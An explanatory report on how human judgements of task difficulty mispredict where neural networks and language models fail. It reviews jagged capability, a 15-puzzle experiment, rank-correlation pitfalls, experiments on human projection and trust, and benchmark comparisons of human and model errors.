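# Why human intuitions about input difficulty mispredict where neural networks fail

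## What makes an input hard for a person and for a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Neural networks run chatbots, recognise images and translate languages, and their mistakes often differ from people's. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model (a neural network that produces text). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that other mathematicians confirmed every step by computer the next day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, contains a picture of some coffee mugs and the question of how many mugs at the front have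 no steam rising from them. Models from several companies failed to give the correct answer, which is four.

Someone who had only heard about the proof would probably not think to check whether a model can count mugs. Skipping that check would be reasonable with a person. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noted that one skill in a person often predicts similar skills, but that the same inference fails for AI. This raises the question of how well people's sense of what is easy or hard predicts where a neural network will fail.

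One pair of examples can't settle that, and a lasting answer has to rest on measurements over many inputs. A mathematician worked with Claude on the proof, while the models had to count the mugs unaided. Examples of models failing easy tasks also go out of date quickly. When Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, in September 2025, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly and people read 89.1%. A year later the best model scored 66.7%, according to Illingworth (2026) in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*. On the page for SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, the claim that people outperform every tested model is now struck out.

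### Human difficulty and model difficulty

An input is a single item that a person or a network has to respond to, such as a photograph with a question, a sum, or a puzzle board.

Human difficulty is how hard an input is for people. Researchers measure it by error rate (the share of people who get it wrong), response time, or people's ratings of how hard the input looks. These measures can disagree. For example, most adults do a long multiplication correctly but slowly. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people to list the capital letters in a sentence, three added or missed a letter, although reviewers had judged the task easy for anyone. Measured difficulty also depends on which people are chosen. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) uses difficulty data from field tests, in which large groups of real students answer the questions. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning,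 uses the difficulty scale of the Art of Problem Solving, a site for young competition mathematicians. A question that is hard for schoolchildren may be trivial for the people who rate competition problems.

Model difficulty is how often a given model fails on an input over repeated runs. Repeated runs are needed because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate. If a model fails on an input 5% of the time, it will still pass six runs in a row about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), and a tester would record the input as easy. An image classifier normally gives the same output for the same picture, so its failure rate on any one picture is either 0 or 1.

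Difficulty can also differ between models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* pools many models, treating them as a class of artificial students, and calculates one machine difficulty for each question. This is convenient, but the pooled figure may not fit any single model.

Putting the two kinds of difficulty together gives four cases.

| | The model rarely fails | The model often fails |
|---|---|---|
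| **Easy for people** | Expected success: people rely on the model, with good reason | Unexpected failure: people neither test for it nor check for it |
| **Hard for people** | Unexpected success: people may not think of using the model | Expected failure: people test here and check the answers |

A person who assumes that the same inputs are hard for people and models will overlook the inputs that are hard for only one of them. Overlooking an input that is hard for people but easy for the model mostly means missing a chance to use the model. Overlooking one that is easy for people but hard for the model is more dangerous, because people expect the model to succeed and so skip the checks that would reveal the failure.

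### What a network learns from and what it receives

Training largely explains why there are inputs in the top right cell. A network has many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a separate program gives the network an example, compares its output with the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right output more probable. It repeats this for many examples. What the network learns depends on which examples are in the training data and how often they appear, and the procedure doesn't take into account how hard people find them.

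*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates all of this with the 15-puzzle, a four-by-four frame holding 15 numbered tiles and one gap, in which the player slides tiles until the numbers are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a string of symbols, with 16 for the starting board, one for each move, and a full stop to mark the end. A conventional algorithm solved a million randomly chosen boards, and Bhatia trained a small language model to continue such strings. The model failed on two of 3,000 new boards. It could not have reached that score by memorising solutions, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

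Bhatia then gave the network a board one move away from the solution. The network made a few moves and then selected a tile that could not move. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

This happened because the training boards were shuffled randomly. Most random boards need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none that close. The puzzles that are easiest for a person were therefore the least familiar to the network.

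Every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from solved, and the network had to play that last move each time it solved a scrambled board. It could therefore finish from a nearly solved board at the end of a long string of moves, but it could not start from one. The network receives different inputs in these two cases, even though a person would consider the boards the same.

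This network is tiny and was trained on one narrow kind of data, so the same explanation won't fit every failure of a large model. Commercial chatbots are trained on text that includes plenty of easy questions. Still, the case shows that problems with more steps aren't always harder for a network, although that is roughly how people judge a puzzle's difficulty.

People and neural networks also receive inputs in different forms. A photograph reaches an image network as a grid of numbers recording the colour at each point, or pixel. Two photographs can look identical to a person and still differ in thousands of these numbers. The grid also doesn't mark where one mug ends and the next begins, so the network has to work that out. Text reaches a language model as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Developers usually fix the list of tokens in advance with a procedure such as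 byte-pair encoding, which merges character sequences that often occur together. The model receives each token as a single symbol, so the letters a person can see in a word are not part of its input.

### Average case and worst case

Whether Bhatia's network is good at the 15-puzzle depends on whether the test measures its average or its worst-case failure rate. If f(x) is a model's failure rate on input x and p(x) is how often x occurs, the average failure rate is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all inputs. The natural choice for p is the deployment distribution, which is how often each input occurs in actual use. The worst-case failure rate is the largest value of f(x) over a set of permitted inputs, however rare the input that produces it.

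The network's average failure rate on randomly shuffled boards is 2 in 3,000, or under 0.1%, but it always fails on some legal boards. A random test would rarely reveal this, because a sample of 3,000 boards has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any board within 20 moves of the solution. The low average also applies only to random shuffling. If the users were people stuck near the end who wanted help with the last few moves, most of the boards would be ones the network had never been trained to start from, and the average failure rate would be very different.

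Testers can estimate a network's average performance by drawing inputs at random, but they have to search for the worst case. If they find no failures, some may still exist.

### Rank correlation

Researchers often use a rank correlation to compare human and model difficulty over many inputs. They rank the inputs from easiest to hardest for people, do the same for the model, and calculate how well the two rankings agree. The usual measure is Spearman's ρ (rho), which is 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

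Take five invented questions, with the model's failure rate measured over 20 runs.

| Question | Human error rate | Human rank | Model failure rate | Model rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 | 40% | 5 | 16 |
| B | 5% | 2 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 10% | 3 | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| D | 30% | 4 | 10% | 3 | 1 |
| E | 60% | 5 | 20% | 4 | 1 |

When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of questions and S is the sum of the last column. Here n is 5 and S is 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. People and the model rank B, C, D and E in the same order, but ρ is still 0 because the remaining question is the one people find easiest and the model fails most often.

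With more questions, the same failure barely lowers the correlation. If the orders agree except that the easiest question for people is the hardest for the model, the formula reduces to ρ = 1 − 6/(n + 1), which is 0.994 for a thousand questions. A tester who looked only at the correlation would conclude that human difficulty was a nearly perfect guide, even though the model fails on the question people find easiest.

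*RIDE* reports a Spearman correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and the average accuracy of language models on them, so problems that people rate as harder do tend to be harder for the models. The ratings are informative, but not enough to replace measuring the models directly. They correlated more weakly, at 0.34, with a second estimate of difficulty for the models, which the researchers obtained by fitting a statistical model of test-taking to the answers of 35 models.

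A model's difficulty concordance is the degree to which its errors fall on the inputs that people find hard or expect to be hard. A rank correlation is one way to measure it.

### Moravec's paradox and the "jagged" terms

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that natural selection has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without noticing the work involved, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like effort.

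Jagged capability is the pattern in which a model solves tasks that people find hard and fails tasks that people find easy. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the current vocabulary to a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. The paper reported an experiment with management consultants and described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence", with the example of a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger. Mollick replied by pointing out the earlier paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have seen it. The wording was still in use in November 2026, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) with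 "the jagged frontier" in its title.

Moravec's paradox and the jagged frontier are different ideas, although people often cite them together. Moravec described a reversal, in which tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If the reversal were exact, the correlation ρ between human and machine difficulty would be −1, and human difficulty would be an excellent predictor once inverted. A jagged frontier makes failures harder to forecast, because machines succeed at some tasks and fail at others that look equally hard, and there is no simple rule to invert.

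### Three claims that need different evidence

Talk of jagged capability tends to run together three claims.

One claim is that people predict whether a model will fail on an input from how hard that input is for humans. Only experiments on people can test this, for instance by asking them to forecast a model's results. The claim could be true even if their forecasts were good.

Another claim is that human difficulty is in fact a poor predictor of model difficulty. Testing it requires measuring both on the same inputs, and those inputs can't be chosen because models fail on them, since a collection of inputs that people find easy and models get wrong will always make human difficulty look useless as a predictor. The answer may well differ between subjects, between models, and depending on whether difficulty is measured by error rates or ratings. For the mathematics problems in *RIDE*, "poor"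 seems too strong.

One solid case is enough to establish that some failures lie where people would not look at all. Bhatia also gave the puzzle network a board that was already solved, where the right response was to end the game at once. The network played several moves and lost. Few people would think of including a finished puzzle in a test of puzzle-solving. Other inputs, such as meaningless strings of characters, have no useful human difficulty rating because they are not tasks that people get right or wrong. They have no place in the human ranking, so no correlation with it can account for them. A model may fail badly on such strings even if its failure rates closely follow human difficulty on every ordinary question.

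## Experiments on where people expect AI to fail

People expect an AI system to fail more often on tasks that people find hard, though they rely on human difficulty less than when they predict another person's performance. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for predicting an AI system's performance from features that predict human performance, such as human difficulty. They built a mathematical model of this habit and tested it on paid online participants and on parents using a chatbot.

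### The model of human projection

The model describes an observer who watches a performer attempt some tasks and predicts how it will do on others. The observer summarizes the performer's ability as a single number. Success becomes more likely as ability rises and less likely as tasks get harder. Designers of school tests make the same assumption when they turn a pupil's answers into a score. Even weak performers usually pass easy tasks, so failing one points strongly to low ability. Passing a hard task points to high ability, because weak performers rarely do it.

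None of this is peculiar to AI. Projection comes in because the observer knows how hard a task is for people but has only a vague idea of how hard it is for the AI, and so blends the two:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The weight λ (lambda) is 0 for someone who doesn't project human difficulty onto the AI and 1 for someone who assumes tasks are as hard for the AI as they are for humans.

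Suppose an observer thinks an AI is equally likely to have high or low ability, and then sees its result on one item. The pass rates in this table are invented.

| What the observer assumes about the item | Pass rate, high ability | Pass rate, low ability | Probability of high ability after a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people, so easy for the AI | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
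| Hard for people, so hard for the AI | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Human difficulty makes no difference | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. A high-ability performer fails the easy item 2% of the time and a low-ability one 30% of the time, so after a failure, the probability that the performer has high ability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30), or about 0.06.

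If the AI's success is unrelated to human difficulty, the last row applies, and one failure on any item should lower the observer's estimate to 0.20. A projecting observer's estimate drops to 0.06 after the easy failure and only to 0.33 after the hard one. This error also affects other forecasts. After the easy failure, the projecting observer gives the AI a 22.5% chance of passing a hard item (0.0625 × 0.60 + 0.9375 × 0.20), when the correct figure would be 66%.

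### Forecasts of ChatGPT's mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux measured human and AI performance on 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from TIMSS, an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the share of adults in an online sample who got it wrong. The AI, GPT-3.5 in the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, answered each problem once.

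ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right and people got 67%. For every ten-point increase in human difficulty, ChatGPT's success rate fell by about one point, too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

The researchers then asked 222 participants to forecast a randomly chosen person's answers and 911 others to forecast ChatGPT's. Each participant worked through ten problems, which gave them a sense of the difficulty, and estimated the percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus. The researchers told the ChatGPT group nothing about human test-takers, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty.

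For every ten-point increase in human difficulty, participants' forecasts fell by about 6.5 points when they were predicting a person's performance and 3.2 points when they were predicting ChatGPT's. They judged ChatGPT's overall performance well, with an average forecast of 80%, but misjudged where it would fail. They overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they forecast about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they forecast about 65%.

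The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto it, or that they project fully but think computers are good at mathematics and so expect ChatGPT to solve most problems. To test the second explanation, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the most optimistic tenth of the people forecasting for a person. The slope for this group was −0.35, close to the slope for ChatGPT, so a high opinion of ChatGPT's ability probably accounts for part of the difference.

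The experiment also tested the update in the table. Participants forecast the result on a hard problem, saw how ChatGPT had done on a different one, and then revised their forecast. As the model predicts, an easy failure lowered forecasts more than a hard failure, and a hard success raised them more than an easy success. But the difference between easy and hard failures was modest, and much smaller than in the invented example. About 9% of people missed the easy items used in the failure groups, and 77% missed the hard ones. Over that range, the estimated slope of 0.076 amounts to a difference of about five percentage points. The corresponding difference for successes was about 13 points.

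GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these results are little guide to how a current model's performance in mathematics relates to human difficulty. The researchers also left out problems that depended on pictures, because ChatGPT could not process images at the time. *Humanity's First Exam* tested recent models on basic tasks, and Kelly and colleagues classed about three-quarters of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. The finding about people's forecasts depends less on the age of the model, though people who have used chatbots for three more years may forecast differently.

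### Delegation after sixty results

Wrong forecasts matter less if people correct them after seeing results, so Dreyfuss and Raux ran a second experiment with feedback. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a random person or to an AI, and after each decision they saw whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems had blue borders and half had green. People got 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones right, while the AI got 66% of each right. At the end, participants chose who would handle ten more problems of each colour, for a larger reward.

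The best policy was to give the AI the green problems and people the blue ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in theory, someone who projects fully will instead use the AI for everything or nothing, even when splitting the work would give better results. If the AI beats people on the green problems, the observer concludes that it is more able and expects it to do better on the blue ones too. An observer who gives the AI no problems sees no results that could correct a low opinion of it.

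Researchers tried to weaken projection by changing how the AI looked. One group met "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group met a "black box" with none of these features. After the 60 decisions, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best division, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

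These percentages come from 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less all-or-nothing use with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the lack of improvement to participants who hadn't realised which colour was harder for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample. That change is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the first result.

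Even with Morgan, most participants found the division that full projection rules out. Some of those who gave the AI every problem may have had unlucky samples. If a participant split the 30 blue problems evenly between people and the AI, the 12-point gap in success rates would have had a standard error of about 16 points. Such luck affected both groups, so it can't explain why the framing made a difference. Giving the AI every problem was also a small mistake, since it would yield an average of 13.2 successes in the final 20 problems, compared with 14.4 for the best division and 10.1 for never using the AI.

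### Unreasonable answers from a parenting chatbot

Outside the laboratory, Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer that people have already checked, so when it fails, it typically gives a sound answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat or discuss the best brand of baby food. Both replies are useless to the parent, but few people would give the second.

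The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with a chatbot, three with useful answers and then two with useless ones. One group saw useless answers that were understandable misreadings, and the other saw strange ones. Separate raters had judged the two kinds equally useless. Confidence in the chatbot fell 80% further in the group that saw strange answers. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of that group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, about six people (1.3%) in the strange-answer group used the chatbot, compared with about fifteen (3.3%) in the other.

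These parents assumed that Dewey shared a person's sense of which questions are alike (human similarity), rather than a person's sense of which are difficult. The result still matters for difficulty because it shows that people lose more trust in an AI system after an error no person would make than after an equally useless one that a person might make. The parents who gave up on Dewey lost access to answers that were mostly good.

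### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) took a more general approach that sets question difficulty aside. They defined the human generalization function as a person's belief that a model will answer question x correctly after seeing how it answered a different question, x′.

The researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw a model's answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly paired questions, people didn't revise it. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to pick out pairs that were likely to change someone's mind, and concentrated the survey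 on those. BERT's success suggests that people generalise in regular ways. It ranked a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that didn't about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the answer shown was correct.

Some of these regularities look like projection. BERT predicted that people would not change their expectations about an LLM's performance on a hard chemistry question after it answered a simple question about colour correctly, but would become less confident in it after a wrong answer. One participant explained a change of mind by saying, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

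How people generalise affects a model's performance because they choose which questions to give it. An average success rate normally uses the same distribution of questions, p(x), for every model. When people choose the questions, the distribution depends on what they believe about the model f, so Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x|f). Under h(x|f), a model can score lower than a rival even if it correctly answers every question the rival does and more, which is impossible when both are tested on the same fixed distribution.

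In their example, two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn before it. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so it is always right. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all of mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the user asks equal numbers of each, the more capable model is wrong a third of the time.

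The general proof uses a question z that the better model gets wrong and a question z′ that the worse model gets right. If people give the better model only z and the worse model only z′, the better model scores 0 and the worse one scores 1. Both questions exist unless the better model is perfect or the worse one is always wrong.

This proves that the reversal is possible but doesn't show how common it is, since h can be chosen arbitrarily. The score is also a rate rather than a count. With 100 questions of each kind, the weaker model in the calculus example gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the stronger gives 200 right and 100 wrong. The user is worse off with the stronger model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

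Vafa and colleagues looked for the reversal in eight language models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. They used BERT to estimate where people expect each model to be right, then scored the model by how well those expectations matched its answers, with an adjustable penalty for trusting a wrong answer. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, but the worst (0.379) for a user who demands 99% confidence.

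That last result is weaker than it sounds, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 in the strictest setting, on 500 sampled pairs of questions. With a penalty this heavy, the score is close to one minus the average probability people would give a model of correctly answering the questions it gets wrong. The estimates therefore imply that people would give any of these models, strong or weak, a little over a 60% chance on questions it fails. This overconfidence in all eight models is a larger problem than GPT-4's slightly lower score.

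### One ability or several

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a related laboratory study, describes both sets of results as evidence that people make anthropomorphic generalisations, treating a language model as if it were a person. An older experiment suggests this explanation is only partly right. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every 12 questions, participants estimated how they and a partner had done. The partner was either another person or an AI, and the researchers matched the human and AI partners for accuracy on each topic.

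Participants who received no feedback estimated, on average, that the AI would get 3.0 more questions right than they did, and that another person would get only 0.8 more right. Those who thought they had done badly on a set of questions also lowered their estimate for the other person, but hardly changed their estimate for the AI. Participants who did receive feedback expected the AI's abilities on the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the AI and human partners had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses. They learned something about their partner's ability on each topic, but after 16 rounds their estimates for the different topics were still too similar.

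This separates two parts of the projection model. People seem more inclined to assume a single ability behind everything when they judge AI than when they judge one another. The idea that AI struggles where people struggle fits their view of AI less well, which agrees with the slopes Dreyfuss and Raux measured. In both respects people underestimate jaggedness, because they expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others. This expectation has limits, because Vafa and colleagues found that people update sparsely, and an answer about a television comedy doesn't change their view of a model's arithmetic.

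### Easy errors that did not reduce use

In an experiment with 577 US adults, people were not less willing to use an AI system that made mistakes on easy tasks than one that made mistakes on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), who report the experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had preregistered the prediction that they would be, which would follow if easy mistakes look worse.

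Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams made of three to seven linked boxes. They saw one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Then they bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

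More errors lowered the bids, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams with errors made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones (p = 0.161, so a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 16% of the time). The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a gap of five cents, which now looks unlikely. A gap of two or three cents is still possible, which would be about as large as the effect of two extra errors.

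The studies conflict less than they appear to. Anthis and colleagues' experiment used only failures, for which Dreyfuss and Raux had found an effect of about five percentage points on beliefs. Anthis and colleagues also found an effect on beliefs. In questionnaires before and after the task, easy errors lowered people's expectations of AI's usefulness more than hard ones did (p = 0.036). The bids showed no such effect, but participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so a bid also reflected how well they thought they could do that. In ordinary use, whether people turn to AI also depends on how much effort they expect to save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, which in its experiments included naming one Olympic medallist. Someone who overestimates those benefits might keep using a chatbot for easy tasks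 after seeing it fail at one.

Anthis and colleagues suggest another reason. They distinguish alignment, which is how well a tool's pattern of errors matches what the user expected, from clarity, which is how certain the user is of that pattern. A calculator can't hold a conversation, but people still trust its arithmetic because its limits are obvious. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, with the errors grouped at one end, so a tool that failed on simple diagrams was about as easy to figure out as one that failed on complex ones. Participants in the belief-updating studies had seen only one answer, so they had no pattern to learn.

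This explanation seems the most useful, but the experiment couldn't test it because it didn't vary clarity. People may even have learned without changing their average bid. Someone who had worked out that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones, so their average over a mixed set would barely change.

The predicted effect did appear among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. In this group, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers hadn't predicted that this group would differ and found the result while exploring the data, so it needs to be replicated. People who know least about AI may rely most on what they know about people, which would explain the result.

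### Bias or sensible default

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A typical user knows what is hard for people but not what data a model was trained on. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid false inferences, but would need many more observations before relying on the system for anything.

The invented pass rates from earlier support this. Suppose an observer doesn't know whether human difficulty matters for a particular AI, and thinks it equally likely that it matters fully or not at all. This observer should put the probability of high ability at 0.15 after a failure on the easy item and 0.29 after a failure on the hard one. An observer who was sure that difficulty is irrelevant would say 0.20 both times. So a person who reasons perfectly but doesn't know whether difficulty matters would still hold an easy failure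 against the AI more than a hard one, and a downward slope in people's forecasts isn't a mistake in itself.

How well the default of expecting models to struggle where people do works depends on the model and the subject. It misled people about GPT-3.5's school mathematics, where human difficulty predicted almost nothing about the model's performance. The competition problems in *RIDE* tended to be harder for models when people rated them harder, so forecasts based on human difficulty would have been better than forecasts that ignored it.

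Projection is harder to defend when people persist in it despite evidence. The Morgan group, whose AI had a name and a typing effect, saw the same kinds of results as the black-box group but was more than twice as likely to give the AI every problem. Those features don't indicate which problems an AI can solve. Part of the difference came from the black box lowering people's expectations of the AI from the start, but most of it remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for that.

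### Forecasts by experts

Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for specialists' errors, but many of their published forecasts concern how good AI will become overall, not which items it will fail. These forecasts have tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a panel surveyed in November and December 2025, finds that AI benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster judged that one of their mid-January predictions about that year's AI capabilities, on the length of software tasks AI could complete, already looked clearly too conservative by early March. These misses don't bear directly on projection, because a forecaster can misjudge AI's overall ability and still be right about which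 tasks are relatively hard for a model.

*SciPredict* (2026) comes closer to forecasts about single items. It asked language models to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and had human experts rate how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on the questions that experts rated as easier and more feasible. The experts were not forecasting any particular model's mistakes, but their ratings would have predicted those mistakes better than the models' stated confidence, which was often high even when the predictions were wrong.

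## Comparisons of human and model errors on the same questions

The accuracy of people's forecasts is limited by how closely human difficulty matches model difficulty. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, measured this relationship for 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023. Those models are now several generations old, but the results still show that human difficulty can predict a model's errors well without identifying any questions that the model reliably answers correctly.

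### Difficulty concordance in 32 older models

The models came from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. They answered five kinds of question: sums with numbers of up to 100 digits, anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, questions about the largest city within a given distance of another, multiple-choice science questions up to graduate level, and text-handling tasks such as extracting the domain from an email address.

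Zhou and colleagues needed one scale of human difficulty for all five tasks. They already had human ratings for the science questions. For the rest, they tried simple formulas, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram, and surveyed people, mostly non-experts, to see which formulas best matched people's expectations of difficulty. They then converted every score to the percentage chance that people would expect an average person to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18 on this scale, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and a 16-letter anagram scores 97.

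Each model answered each question in 15 different wordings, so a question's difficulty for a model is the share of wordings the model got wrong, rather than its failure rate over repeated runs. Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for the BLOOM models on addition.

But the models also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and it was nearly perfect on the easier ones only in science.

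A correlation can't reveal this problem, so Zhou and colleagues used a stricter measure of difficulty concordance. It is highest for a model that succeeds on every question up to some level of difficulty and fails on every harder one. For example, suppose two models answer ten questions ranked by human difficulty. Model A fails 5% of the time on the easiest question, 15% on the next, and so on up to 95% on the hardest. Its failure rates follow the human order exactly, so its rank correlation ρ is 1. Model B never fails on the first five questions and always fails on the last five. The ties in its failure rates lower its ρ to 0.87. Yet a person can use model B safely by keeping to the easier half, while model A might fail on any of the ten questions.

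Developers had further trained some of the 32 models to follow instructions or to produce answers that people rated highly. These models got more answers right than the raw versions and avoided fewer questions, but had lower concordance by the stricter measure. They tended to give a plausible wrong answer where a raw model might produce text that was not an answer, and people who checked these wrong answers often accepted them.

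The study did not include models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as current models do, so its finding about easy questions needed to be retested on them.

### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Cloud designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure how reliably current models do elementary tasks. They began with simple mistakes that people had shared on social media, sorted these into 23 skills, and wrote new prompts for each skill. A prompt had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and so simple that a failure would look absurd. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

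Kelly and colleagues called each of these prompts a seed and wrote variants that changed the names, order or layout but not the task. They kept a variant only if at least one model in a panel of seven failed on it.

Four human raters then attempted each of 315 seeds, with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad but no calculator or web search. They got 80.3% of the answers right, which is low for tasks that reviewers had judged easy. Another reviewer attributed nearly all the errors to slips by the raters rather than flaws in the questions. The team dropped any seed that fewer than three of its four raters had solved, and removed many more for ambiguity and similar defects. That left 136 families of four prompts, 544 in total. The raters had answered correctly 90.8% of the time on the remaining seeds.

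Eighteen models answered every prompt six times. If a model gets c of its n runs right, two formulas estimate what would happen over k runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 when b is larger than a. The first formula gives the chance that at least one of the k runs is right, and the second gives the chance that all of them are. If five of six runs on a prompt are right, pass@4 is 1, because any four runs include a right one, and pass^4 is 5/15, or one third.

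The researchers' main score multiplies the pass^4 values of the four prompts in a family, so it estimates the chance of 16 right answers in 16 runs. Small failure rates compound under this rule. If runs are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time on every prompt would pass a family about 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶).

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right in 97.8% of single runs. If its failures had been spread evenly across prompts, its family score would have been 70%. It actually scored 92.4% because its failures were concentrated on about 2% of the prompts, which it got wrong nearly every time, and it was almost perfectly consistent on the rest. The lowest-ranked model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right in 68.7% of single runs and had a family score of 18.6%.

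Humans and models struggled with different skills. Across the 19 skills with at least five seeds, human and model accuracy had a Spearman correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models.

This order depends on the models' reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before it answers. Kelly and colleagues compared people with models at the highest setting, where GPT-6.2 Astra had a family score of 98.3% on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 90.2% on vision. At low effort, its scores were 57.2% and 83.7%, the same order as for people. Whether human difficulty predicts which category a model does worse on can therefore depend on a setting that many users never look at.

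In the final set, the models did no better on the seeds that all four people had solved. They averaged 89% on those 86 seeds and 93% on the 50 that one person had missed. At least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86, but this is weak evidence of difficulty because, with 108 runs per seed, a 1% failure rate would produce at least one failure about two-thirds of the time. The 89% average is stronger evidence that the models could fail where all four people succeeded.

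Different models tended to fail on the same prompts. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three together accounted for 11. Reviewers had judged the four variants equivalent, but no one tested people on them, so the one most models failed may have been harder for people too.

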